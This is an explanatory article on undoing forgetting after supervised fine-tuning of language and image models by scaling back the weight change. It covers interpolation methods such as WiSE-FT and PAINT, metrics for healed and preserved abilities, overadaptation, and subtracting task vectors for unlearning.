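# Recovering base-model capabilities after supervised fine-tuning by shrinking the weight change: methods and trade-offs

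## What fine-tuning changes in a model and how the damage is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing language model on example inputs paired with the outputs a developer wants. It is the standard way to make a general model better at one task, such as answering medical questions, but it also tends to make the model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. Since 2021, researchers have developed repairs that take little compute and can be applied after fine-tuning. Each repair computes the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then undoes part of it.

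Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, report an unusually severe case of damage from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with about four billion weights, on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model's MedQA score rose from 63.1% to 75.3%. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a short passage, rose from 50.6% to 87.8%, although HellaSwag is unrelated to medicine. But its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, or from 1,226 correct answers out of 1,319 to 15.

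Abro and Tahir ran nine tests outside medicine on the model before and after:

| Test | Subject | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Change, from unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 93.0 | 1.1 | −91.8 |
| Math-500 | competition mathematics | 53.2 | 26.4 | −26.8 |
| TriviaQA | trivia, free answers | 47.7 | 36.7 | −10.9 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 34.6 | 30.3 | −4.3 |
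| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another | 84.6 | 82.7 | −1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 86.4 | 91.4 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 65.5 | 75.5 | +10.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.4 | 75.5 | +15.1 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 50.6 | 87.8 | +37.2 |
| Average | | 64.0 | 56.4 | −7.6 |

The average is almost useless here. A fall of 7.6 points suggests a mild, general decline, but the model improved a lot on some tests and scored close to zero on one. The average can also rise while one ability gets worse. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned the same model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, its average rose from 64.0% to 74.8% while its Math-500 score dropped by 8.4 points. They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, and 13 of the 14 resulting models scored at least three points below the original on at least one test. The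 MedQA collapse was by far the largest drop, but they trained only once per model and task, so its exact size might not recur in a second run.

### The weight change

A language model computes its output from its weights, which are billions of numbers stored mostly in large matrices. For each batch of examples, the training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to make the desired output more probable, then moves it slightly in that direction. SFT applies this procedure to weights that already encode a great deal. It minimises only the error on the new examples, and as Abro and Tahir point out, no term in that objective protects unrelated abilities. A weight that matters for arithmetic will move if moving it improves answers about medicine, or just because of the random order of the examples.

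The *base model* is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which the fine-tuning in question started. It may be a raw pretrained model, or one that developers had already taught to follow instructions, as with Qwen3.5-4B. Subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives the *delta*, which many researchers call a task vector:

Δ = fine-tuned weights − base weights

A repair then builds a new model from the base and some reduced version of the delta. In the simplest version one number, the *scaling factor* λ, sets the share of the delta to keep:

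repaired weights = base weights + λΔ

*Shrinking* is the common name for several ways of reducing the delta, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Suppose a model has just two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and fine-tuning moves them to 0.58 and −0.22. The delta is (0.08, −0.02). *Interpolation* multiplies the whole delta by a number λ, so every weight moves the same fraction of the way back to its base value. Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Keeping half of the delta gives 0.54 and −0.21, and keeping a quarter gives 0.52 and −0.205. *Sparsification* deletes some entries of the delta. Deleting the smaller entry in this example gives 0.58 and −0.20; on a real model, sparsification can delete nine entries out of ten. Other methods break each matrix of changes into patterns that move many weights together, and drop some of the patterns.

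The same arithmetic applies to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It trains two small matrices beside each large weight matrix, which stays fixed. The product of the two small matrices is the delta, and merging adds it to the large matrix.

The meaning of the scaling factor α varies between papers. Abro and Tahir use α for the share of the fine-tuned weights, so their α is λ. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, use α for the share of the base weights, so λ = 1 − α. An α of 0.8 therefore keeps 80% of the weight change in the first notation and 20% in the second.

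Shrinking the delta helps only if the damage fades faster than the gain as λ decreases. In the MedQA case it does, and a reduced delta keeps most of the medical gain while restoring most of the mathematical ability. If both scores changed in proportion to λ, halving the delta would put the model halfway between its old and new scores, at about 69% on MedQA and 47% on GSM8K, which would not be a useful model. The weights and the scores have no simple relation, so whether the damage fades faster has to be tested for each model.

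### Lost knowledge and suppressed knowledge

The fine-tuned model may still be able to do arithmetic despite scoring 1.1% on GSM8K. A test score depends both on what a model has stored and on whether the prompt draws it out in a form that the scoring program accepts.

All seven fine-tunings of Qwen3.5-4B, on material from medicine to pronouns, raised its HellaSwag score to between 85% and 88%. Seven unrelated datasets are unlikely to have each taught the model the same amount of common sense. Practice on short questions with fixed answers probably taught it to answer in the expected form. The same habit may have hurt its GSM8K score after fine-tuning on MedQA, since a MedQA answer is one option out of four while a GSM8K answer is a number at the end of a worked calculation. This is a guess, because Abro and Tahir report the scores but not the failed answers. Practice in short answers also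 can't fully explain the collapse, because the model still scored 91.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no.

Harmon and colleagues examined failed answers from nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken from before and after a further stage of training. Models trained heavily on code would follow an answer about a US president with program code, which often contained the answer. Other models, when the options were themselves numbers, gave the number instead of the option's letter, which the test required. A program that searches the output for a letter marks all of these wrong. With a bare chat-style prompt, models specialised in code or mathematics appeared to have forgotten a lot, but much of the forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format. Harmon and colleagues also replaced the search program with a second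 language model that picked out the answers. This made less difference than changing the prompt. One or two extreme results became less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same. Format failures can therefore be large, but they do not account for forgetting in general.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) gave a broader account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A language model has to infer from its prompt which task to do. They argue that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the new task but leaves the old ability in place, so a different prompt can bring it back. Harmon and colleagues place the paper among the studies reporting high forgetting.

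Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined fine-tuning more directly in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. One network could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. A network can get these strings right by counting the old letter and adding the difference, but this shortcut fails on strings where the difference varies. Jain and colleagues called such a thin addition on top of an intact ability a "wrapper", and found that fine-tuning mostly produced wrappers. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, and a few steps of training on some of the original data revived the ability. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's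 internal activity, could still extract the old answers.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) extended the argument to large language models and described task performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge. Task alignment is roughly how readily the model applies its stored knowledge to a given task. A drop in either one lowers the task score, so the score alone cannot show which has dropped.

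Two studies from late 2026 make it likely that both kinds of loss occur, at different speeds. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models train only on new facts, recall of the old facts collapses, recovers as training continues, and only later declines permanently. The paper reproduces this sequence in a very small memory model, which suggests a mechanism. Fine-tuning may first shift the stored representations of all the old facts in one common direction. This shift hides the facts but preserves their positions relative to one another, and normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network) reverses it once the model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss. A single accuracy measurement therefore cannot show whether a model is in the temporary slump or has lost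 the facts.

Jain and colleagues used relearning speed to help judge whether fine-tuning had erased an ability or only suppressed it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that relearning can slow down even while the ability survives. In its experiment, fine-tuning suppressed some rules of an artificial grammar, and the researchers then retrained the network on the original grammar from checkpoints taken throughout the fine-tuning. The longer the fine-tuning had run, the longer the network took to produce the suppressed rules again. This slowdown began while a probe could still read the rules from the network almost perfectly, because fine-tuning had made the rules less and less probable as output and retraining had to reverse that first. From the latest checkpoint, when the internal representations were gone, the network relearned most levels of the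 grammar more slowly than a network with random weights. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence that an ability survived, but slow relearning is only weak evidence that it was lost.

Shrinking the delta can restore knowledge whether fine-tuning destroyed it or only hid it, because the repair moves the weights back towards a model that had the old ability in full. A successful repair therefore does not prove that the fine-tuned model still held the knowledge, which may have come back with the base weights. *Forgetting* is best defined by behaviour, as a fall in performance on something the base model could do, whatever the cause. It is not limited to facts, since Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found that robustness and default behaviours drift too.

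### Healed, preserved and retained

The quality of a repair depends on how much damage it undoes and how much of the benefit it keeps. Abro and Tahir measure these separately. They first classify each test outside the target task by how fine-tuning changed the model's score. A test counts as damaged if the fine-tuned model scores at least three points below the base model, improved if it scores at least three points above, and unchanged otherwise. Three points is about three times the drift they measured in their own test set-up. Their 14 fine-tuned models and nine tests give 126 combinations, of which 30 were damaged, 55 improved and 41 unchanged.

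On a damaged test, the share of the damage that the repair reverses is

healed = (repaired − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned) × 100%

If the base model scores 80, the fine-tuned model 50 and the repaired model 74, the repair has won back 24 of 30 lost points and has healed 80% of the damage. On an improved test, the share of the gain that survives is

preserved = (repaired − base) / (fine-tuned − base) × 100%

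so that a test which went from 50 to 70 in fine-tuning and stands at 65 after the repair has preserved 75% of its gain. On the target task itself the measure is a plain ratio:

task retention = repaired / fine-tuned × 100%

If a target score falls from 75 to 72, task retention is 96%. Abro and Tahir average each measure over the tests or models it applies to.

No single one of these numbers is informative alone. Discarding the fine-tuning altogether and going back to the base model heals 100% of the damage by definition, and leaves the developer with the model they had before they started. Doing nothing preserves 100% of the gains, and heals nothing. With the invented scores from above, and a base score of 60 on the target task:

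| Model | Damaged test | Improved test | Target task | Healed | Preserved | Task retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 50 | 70 | 75 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Back to the base model | 80 | 50 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Repaired | 74 | 65 | 72 | 80% | 75% | 96% |

Task retention, the 80% in the middle row, is the easiest of the three measures to misread. The formula divides by the fine-tuned score, not by the gain from fine-tuning, so a model that has lost the whole gain still gets credit for what the base model could do. Abro and Tahir describe 0 as the value at which none of the gain on the target task is left, but returning their MedQA model to its base would score 84%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the second model in their study, fine-tuned on a question-answering set called WikiQA, the figure is 99%, because fine-tuning had barely improved it on that task. Averaged over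 all 14 fine-tuned models, a complete return to base would give a task retention of about 78%. A reported value in the high seventies may therefore mean that a repair removed all of the gain from fine-tuning.

To rank repairs by a single number, Abro and Tahir add a fourth figure that checks for new harm, the share of unchanged tests on which the repaired model stays within three points of the base. They then combine all four figures using harmonic means. A harmonic mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so neither a return to the base model nor an untouched fine-tuned model can score above zero.

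The healed and preserved percentages are unreliable when the difference they divide by is small. Of the 30 damaged results, 19 fell by between three and ten points. If a test score fell by three points, a random change of one point in the repaired score changes the healed percentage by 33 percentage points. Yet that test counts as much in the average as GSM8K, where the score fell by 92 points. The healed percentage is most trustworthy where the damage was large, but only four of the 30 falls exceeded 20 points.

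### Counting single answers

All of these measures compare total scores, which can hide gains and losses that offset each other. If a model's accuracy on a test falls from 80% to 70%, it may have lost 10% of the questions and gained none, or lost 25% and gained 15%. Harmon and colleagues argue that the difference matters for knowledge, because recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare answers question by question. Their raw measure of forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it. The share that went from wrong to right is backward transfer, and the change in accuracy is backward transfer minus F. In their tests, the question-by-question count found considerably more forgetting than the totals did. Totals can also make a repair look complete when it raises a score from 50%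 back to 80%, even if some of the correct answers are to questions that the base model got wrong.

On multiple-choice tests some of these switches are luck. A model that guessed correctly the first time and incorrectly the second has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Random picks are wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so the wrong answers show how many lucky ones there must have been. If *a* is the accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is

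lucky = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The expected forgetting from chance is the lucky share before training multiplied by the error rate after it, and the corrected figure is what remains of F:

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_corrected = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is two points. The model was wrong on 20% of the questions before training, which implies lucky guesses on another 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%. If no question went from wrong to right, the uncorrected forgetting F is 10 points and the corrected forgetting is 8. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but give the result as "only about 6%", which does not follow from their formula. That figure appears in both the October 2025 text and the 2026 ICLR conference version.

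The formula itself probably corrects too little. The questions a model guessed correctly are the ones it is most likely to miss later, but the formula assumes they have the same error rate as all the others. For example, a model that knows 73.3% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 80%. If it takes the test again with no training in between and makes new guesses, three quarters of the 6.7% it had guessed correctly will turn wrong, an apparent forgetting of 5 points. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points (6.7% times an error rate of 20%), which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting in a model that has not changed.

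Harmon and colleagues checked their correction against a stricter count that uses only questions on which a model gave the same result in two separate runs before training, and again in two runs after it. The two measures correlated closely across their tests. This supports using corrected forgetting to compare models or subjects, but it is weaker support for the absolute level, since two measures can correlate almost perfectly even if one is always a few points too high.

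## Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights (2021–2022)

The early evidence for interpolation comes from image classifiers. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images without training on the specific categories, by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picking the closest match. Like a language model, it has broad abilities that fine-tuning can damage.

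Fine-tuning in this case reduced robustness, meaning accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then tested it on ImageNet and on five other collections that show the same kinds of object differently. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost ten points, but accuracy on paintings, sketches and unusual photographs fell, in one case by more than twelve points. A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy could easily miss this loss. In one comparison, two learning rates (the size of the steps in training) gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, while accuracy on the other collections differed by as much as 8 points.

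Their remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each weight's values from before and after:

averaged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

This is the same as base + λΔ, and the α in the paper is λ. The result is one ordinary model that costs no more to run than the original, and trying another λ takes no further training. With λ = 0.5, the averaged model beat both the base model and the fine-tuned model on all six tests:

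| Test | Images | Base (%) | λ = 0.5 (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (target) | photographs | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | newly collected photographs | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and the like | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that fooled an older model | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
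| Average of the five shifted tests | | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on six further shifted tests with other target datasets. Averaging at λ = 0.5 raised the fine-tuned model's score by between 1.7 and 23.2 points, and cost at most 0.3 points on the target:

| Shifted test | Base | λ = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 66.5 | 23.2 |
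| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 95.9 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 9.0 |
| iWildCam (wildlife in new places) | 15.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 6.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images, worst region) | 23.8 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (small photographs) | 88.8 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (small photographs) | 92.5 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 1.7 |

The range combines two effects. Fine-tuning had lowered only the two video scores, and averaging recovered 79% and 96% of those losses. Fine-tuning had already raised the scores on the other four tests, and averaging raised them further. The video results also come from a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changed only the network's last layer.

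The loss in target score can also exceed 0.3 points. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer on ImageNet, averaging at λ = 0.5 lowered the target score from 85.2% to 83.7%. They still recommend 0.5 as a default when a developer knows nothing about the images the model will be used on. Averaged over ImageNet and the shifted tests, the score at 0.5 was within 0.4 points of the score at the best λ, although the gap reached 2.4 points on one test.

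### Adding a skill without losing the others

WiSE-FT protected one skill against changes in the images. Much of the same team then asked whether averaging could also protect unrelated skills, which is closer to the problem of forgetting in language models. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) started with nine tasks that CLIP did badly, including recognising digits, traffic signs, car models and land use in satellite images. CLIP could match a well-known older network on ImageNet, yet it read handwritten digits less accurately than a simple statistical model using only raw pixels.

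Their method, PAINT (patching with interpolation), uses the same average as WiSE-FT with two changes. It keeps CLIP's caption-based last layer fixed, so the repaired model can still sort images into any categories a user describes. Ilharco and colleagues also tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the best average accuracy on images held out of training from the new task and from ImageNet, which stood in for everything the model could already do.

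On the nine tasks, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points over the base model and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. These gains are not comparable with those on the six further WiSE-FT tests, which are measured from the fine-tuned model. Choosing λ with another image dataset instead of ImageNet made little difference. That is reassuring for a developer who cannot test every old ability, but all the replacement datasets were for image classification.

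The new skills also carried over to cases outside the fine-tuning data. CLIP is poor at counting, so Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures of 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. After averaging, its accuracy on pictures of 3, 7 or 10 objects had risen from 59% to over 99%, while its ImageNet accuracy had fallen by less than half a percentage point.

Averaging worked better on larger models. Fine-tuning changed their weights and internal activity proportionally less, which may be why they lost less of their original ability. Averaging worked less well on ResNets, an older type of network, than on transformers of similar size. It also helped when a model learned the nine tasks one after another, which can compound forgetting. On a score that gives equal weight to ImageNet and the nine tasks, a small CLIP model trained this way ended 4.6 points below its starting point without averaging and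 11 points above it with averaging after each task. Some forgetting remained, and training on all nine tasks together still gave better results.

Ilharco and colleagues compared PAINT with stopping training early, using a smaller learning rate and penalising movement away from the base weights. All three give roughly the same trade-off curve between new and old skills as interpolation. The advantage of interpolation was convenience, since a developer can choose a different point on the curve without retraining.

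### Why half the change can keep most of the gain

A short calculation shows why the damage can fade faster than the gain as λ falls. It concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and it needs two assumptions. Fine-tuning has reached the lowest point of the loss on the target task, at least along the line between the two models, and the base model sits at the lowest point of the loss on the old task. Near its lowest point a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so

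target loss = lowest value + A(1 − λ)²

old-task loss = lowest value + Dλ²

The constants A and D say how steep the two parabolas are. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 reduces the target loss by A in total. At an intermediate λ, the part still missing is A(1 − λ)², and so

share of the gain kept = 1 − (1 − λ)² = 2λ − λ²

share of the damage remaining = λ²

At λ = 0.3, the model keeps 51% of the gain and 9% of the damage. At λ = 0.5 it keeps 75% and 25%, and at λ = 0.7 it keeps 91% and 49%. The difference between the two shares is 2λ(1 − λ), which is largest at λ = 0.5, so there is some justification for the popular default of 0.5 if both tasks matter equally.

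The advantage comes from the flat bottoms of the two curves. The last stretch of fine-tuning improves the target task only slightly, because the target curve is nearly flat there, but it harms the old task a lot, because the old-task curve is steep at that distance from the base. Removing the last tenth of the delta loses 1% of the gain and reverses 19% of the damage. The number of weights doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the straight line between the two models.

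Wortsman and colleagues measured the accuracy of a smaller CLIP model at 21 values of λ. Fine-tuning had raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% and lowered its ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.6% to 65.6%.

| λ | Gain kept on ImageNet, calculated | Measured | Damage remaining on ImageNet-R, calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 9% | none (2.5 points above base) |
| 0.5 | 75% | 103% | 25% | none (1.1 points above base) |
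| 0.7 | 91% | 110% | 49% | 20% |

The measured trade-off was better than the calculated one at every point. One reason is that both scores peaked between the original and fine-tuned weights. ImageNet accuracy was highest near λ = 0.7 and ImageNet-R accuracy near λ = 0.25, so both improved together over part of the range. The formula explains reasonably well why interpolation can work at all, but it predicts scores poorly.

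The formula can also underestimate the damage, and interpolation has since given disappointing results on some widely used language models. The base model may not be at the lowest point of the curve for a given old task. If that curve already slopes upwards at λ = 0, part of the damage grows in proportion to λ, and small values of λ do more harm than the formula suggests. The parabola is also a good approximation only near the bottom of the curve, and long or aggressive fine-tuning can produce a delta large enough to move the weights well outside that region.

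Accuracy on a single question changes abruptly with λ because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 2 units of score in the base model and trails it by 1 after fine-tuning. If the scores change linearly with λ, the lead is 2 − 3λ. The model then answers correctly only when λ is below two thirds, so reducing λ from 1 to 0.7 doesn't correct the answer, but reducing it to 0.6 does. Over many questions that switch at different values of λ, the jumps average out. But if all the questions depend on one shared habit, such as the form in which the model gives its answer, the whole test score may jump within a narrow range of λ.

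The most serious failure is a barrier between the two models, where the loss rises instead of falling smoothly. Averaged models in that region can be worse than both the original and the fine-tuned model.

### When the line between two models is safe

Separately trained networks usually have a barrier between them. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging two such networks gave a classifier no better than one with random weights. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, showed the same problem with text. They trained a model from scratch with the same design as DistilGPT-2, a small language model. Both models could generate text, but models made by interpolating between their weights failed at basic language modelling.

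One likely reason is that a network's internal units have no natural order. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights then blends units with unrelated functions. Rofin and colleagues mention a related conjecture that most barriers between trained networks would vanish if someone first put the units in matching order.

Fine-tuning starts from units that already have functions, and usually changes them only a little. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. As they moved the weights in a straight line from the negative copy to the positive one, the text became steadily more positive and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text) stayed stable. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" for this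 property in 2020. Two networks have it if accuracy does not drop anywhere on the straight line between their weights.

That definition suits two models of similar accuracy. A base model and its fine-tuned version can be far apart on the target task, so Wortsman and colleagues used a related condition:

accuracy at λ ≥ (1 − λ) × base accuracy + λ × fine-tuned accuracy

The right-hand side is what a developer would get by choosing one of the two models at random for each image, picking the fine-tuned one with probability λ. On ImageNet and all five shifted tests, the averaged model did at least this well at every λ. Wortsman and colleagues did not prove that this always holds, and they describe the exact shape of the loss between the two models as an open problem.

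When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, however, there is a simple proof that averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features *h*, and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to get one score per category. Both models share the same *h*, so

h × [(1 − λ)W_base + λW_fine-tuned] = (1 − λ)(h × W_base) + λ(h × W_fine-tuned)

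The left side is the output of the averaged model, and the right side is the average of the two models' outputs. Suppose the base model scores a drawing of a lemon 6 for "lemon" and 3 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 4 and 5. At λ = 0.5 the average scores are 5 and 4, so the drawing counts as a lemon, because the base model's 3-point lead for "lemon" is larger than the fine-tuned model's 1-point lead for "tennis ball".

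Wortsman and colleagues found that the model with the larger lead tended to be the one better suited to the images, with the fine-tuned model leading by more on ImageNet and the base model on the shifted images. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the average followed the base model more often, except on ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's. The two models also made different mistakes, so averaging could correct some of them.

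When every layer changes, the equality is no longer exact, because each layer transforms the output of the one before. Rofin and colleagues point out that if the delta is small enough, a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights, so averaging weights approximates averaging outputs. This also helps explain the absence of barriers. Common loss functions are convex in the outputs, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. If the outputs change linearly between the two sets of weights, the loss therefore cannot form a barrier between them.

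### Overadaptation

In the calculation with two parabolas, the target score is best at λ = 1. But averaging at λ = 0.5 raised target accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points on all seven datasets for which Wortsman and colleagues report it. Interpolation later spread to language models, where Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They use *overadaptation* to mean fine-tuning that goes so far that it hurts performance on the task it was meant to improve.

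Their explanation involves two sources of error, bias and variance. A model that has adapted too little has high bias because it still reflects the old task where the new one differs. If it has adapted too much, it has high variance because it has also learned quirks of its training examples, such as mislabelled answers. Averaging with the base model restores some bias and removes some variance.

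Hao and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where each answer is a weighted sum of many inputs plus random noise, and learning means finding the weights. Their setting has many more weights than examples, as large networks often do. The "base model" is the smallest set of weights that fits the old task's examples exactly. Fine-tuning then finds the weights closest to the base that fit every new example exactly, noise included. The true weights of the two tasks have a common part and a part that differs at random. For this kind of fine-tuning, their estimate of the error on new data from the target task simplifies to

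target error ≈ C + B(1 − λ)² + Vλ²

The term with B is the bias and the term with V is the variance. C is error that no choice of λ can remove, because the examples carry no information about it. Without noise V is zero, and this is the earlier parabola with its lowest point at λ = 1. With noise, the lowest point moves back to

best λ = B / (B + V)

If B is 4 and V is 1, the best λ is 0.8, which gives a removable error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned model and 4 for the base model. Any λ between 0.6 and 1 beats full fine-tuning on the target task, but the usual default of λ = 0.5 does worse, with a removable error of 1.25. In the same setting, the error added on the old task is proportional to λ², as in the simpler calculation.

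A penalty on distance from the base weights also reduces overfitting, and Hao and colleagues use one to represent early stopping. Their theorem guarantees further improvement on the target task from averaging only if the penalty is weaker than ideal. For the combined error on both tasks, the guarantee extends to penalties up to twice the ideal strength. The proof also assumes substantial noise and a new task whose inputs vary in far fewer ways than the old task's. It applies to real networks only through the small-delta approximation, so it provides little evidence about fine-tuning that changes the weights a lot.

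Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, with seven to nine billion weights each, on Dolly, a set of instructions with model answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They chose λ from nine values, using a separate set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the test.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
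|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, averaged with the base | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from the base | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged with the base | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging helped in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. The gains for Llama are the least certain. When Hao and colleagues trained one averaged Llama model five times with different random seeds, its scores ranged from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the lowest equaled the score without averaging. The gains for Qwen and Gemma, 0.16 to 0.29 points, were clearly larger than that standard deviation, but Hao and colleagues report no repeat runs for those two models. The table also has no averaged version of the model without a penalty, the case that would matter most to a developer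 with an ordinary fine-tuned model. On two tests of general knowledge and common sense, the averaged Llama models balanced old and new abilities better than the fine-tuned ones, especially at λ above 0.5.

A test from October 2026 shows both effects in one model, a large gain on old abilities and a small one on the target. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a CLIP-style model to name 200 bird species. They then tested it on those species and on 348 bird categories that were not in the training data:

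| λ | Birds in the training data (%) | Other birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

At λ = 0.5, accuracy on the other birds rose from 71.6% to 82.3%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy, and the target score did not fall. More than half of the loss came from the last quarter of the weight change, which added nothing to the target score. A second model, fine-tuned on descriptions of the birds as well as their names, improved from 76.0% to 82.0% on the other birds, again with no loss on the target. Both results come from a single random seed and one type of model. Fine-tuning had also improved the target score by little more than two points, so averaging had little improvement to lose.

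Onda and colleagues also found that the more the weights changed late in training, the more accuracy on categories outside the training data tended to fall. The correlation was 0.73 across 78 comparisons, which covered four models and several datasets. This is consistent with the idea that the last part of a large weight change does the most harm, but it does not prove that the change caused the loss.

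## Subtracting weight changes, and what shrinking does to unlearning (2022–2026)

Interpolation uses values of λ between 0 and 1, but the formula base + λΔ works with any number. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, explored the rest of the line. They call calculations with deltas task arithmetic. For the two-weight model used earlier, whose delta was (0.08, −0.02), the line runs like this:

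| λ | Operation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | extrapolates beyond the fine-tuned model | 0.62, −0.23 |
| 1 | gives the fine-tuned model | 0.58, −0.22 |
| 0.5 | shrinks the delta | 0.54, −0.21 |
| 0 | gives the base model | 0.50, −0.20 |
| −1 | subtracts the delta from the base | 0.42, −0.18 |

Ilharco and colleagues proposed subtracting weight changes, which they call negation, as a way to make a model unlearn chosen knowledge or behaviour, so that it no longer shows it. Unlearning also changes the weights, so a later post-hoc repair may shrink that change along with the others.

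### Unlearning by subtraction

The developer starts with a base model that already has the unwanted ability and fine-tunes a copy on the material to remove, which strengthens that ability. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives the delta. The developer then subtracts a multiple of the delta from the original weights, choosing the multiple by tests on held-out data. If a small step along the delta makes toxic text more likely, a small step the other way should make it less likely.

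Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, now a very old language model. They fine-tuned it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, subtracted the delta, and ran a toxicity classifier on 1,000 texts from the result. They also subtracted the deltas of eight image tasks from CLIP models, and used ImageNet to check for side effects. The CLIP figures here are averages for the largest model:

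| Change to the model | CLIP, tasks to forget (%) | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | GPT-2, toxic texts (%) | GPT-2, perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the unwanted material | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Subtracting that delta | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
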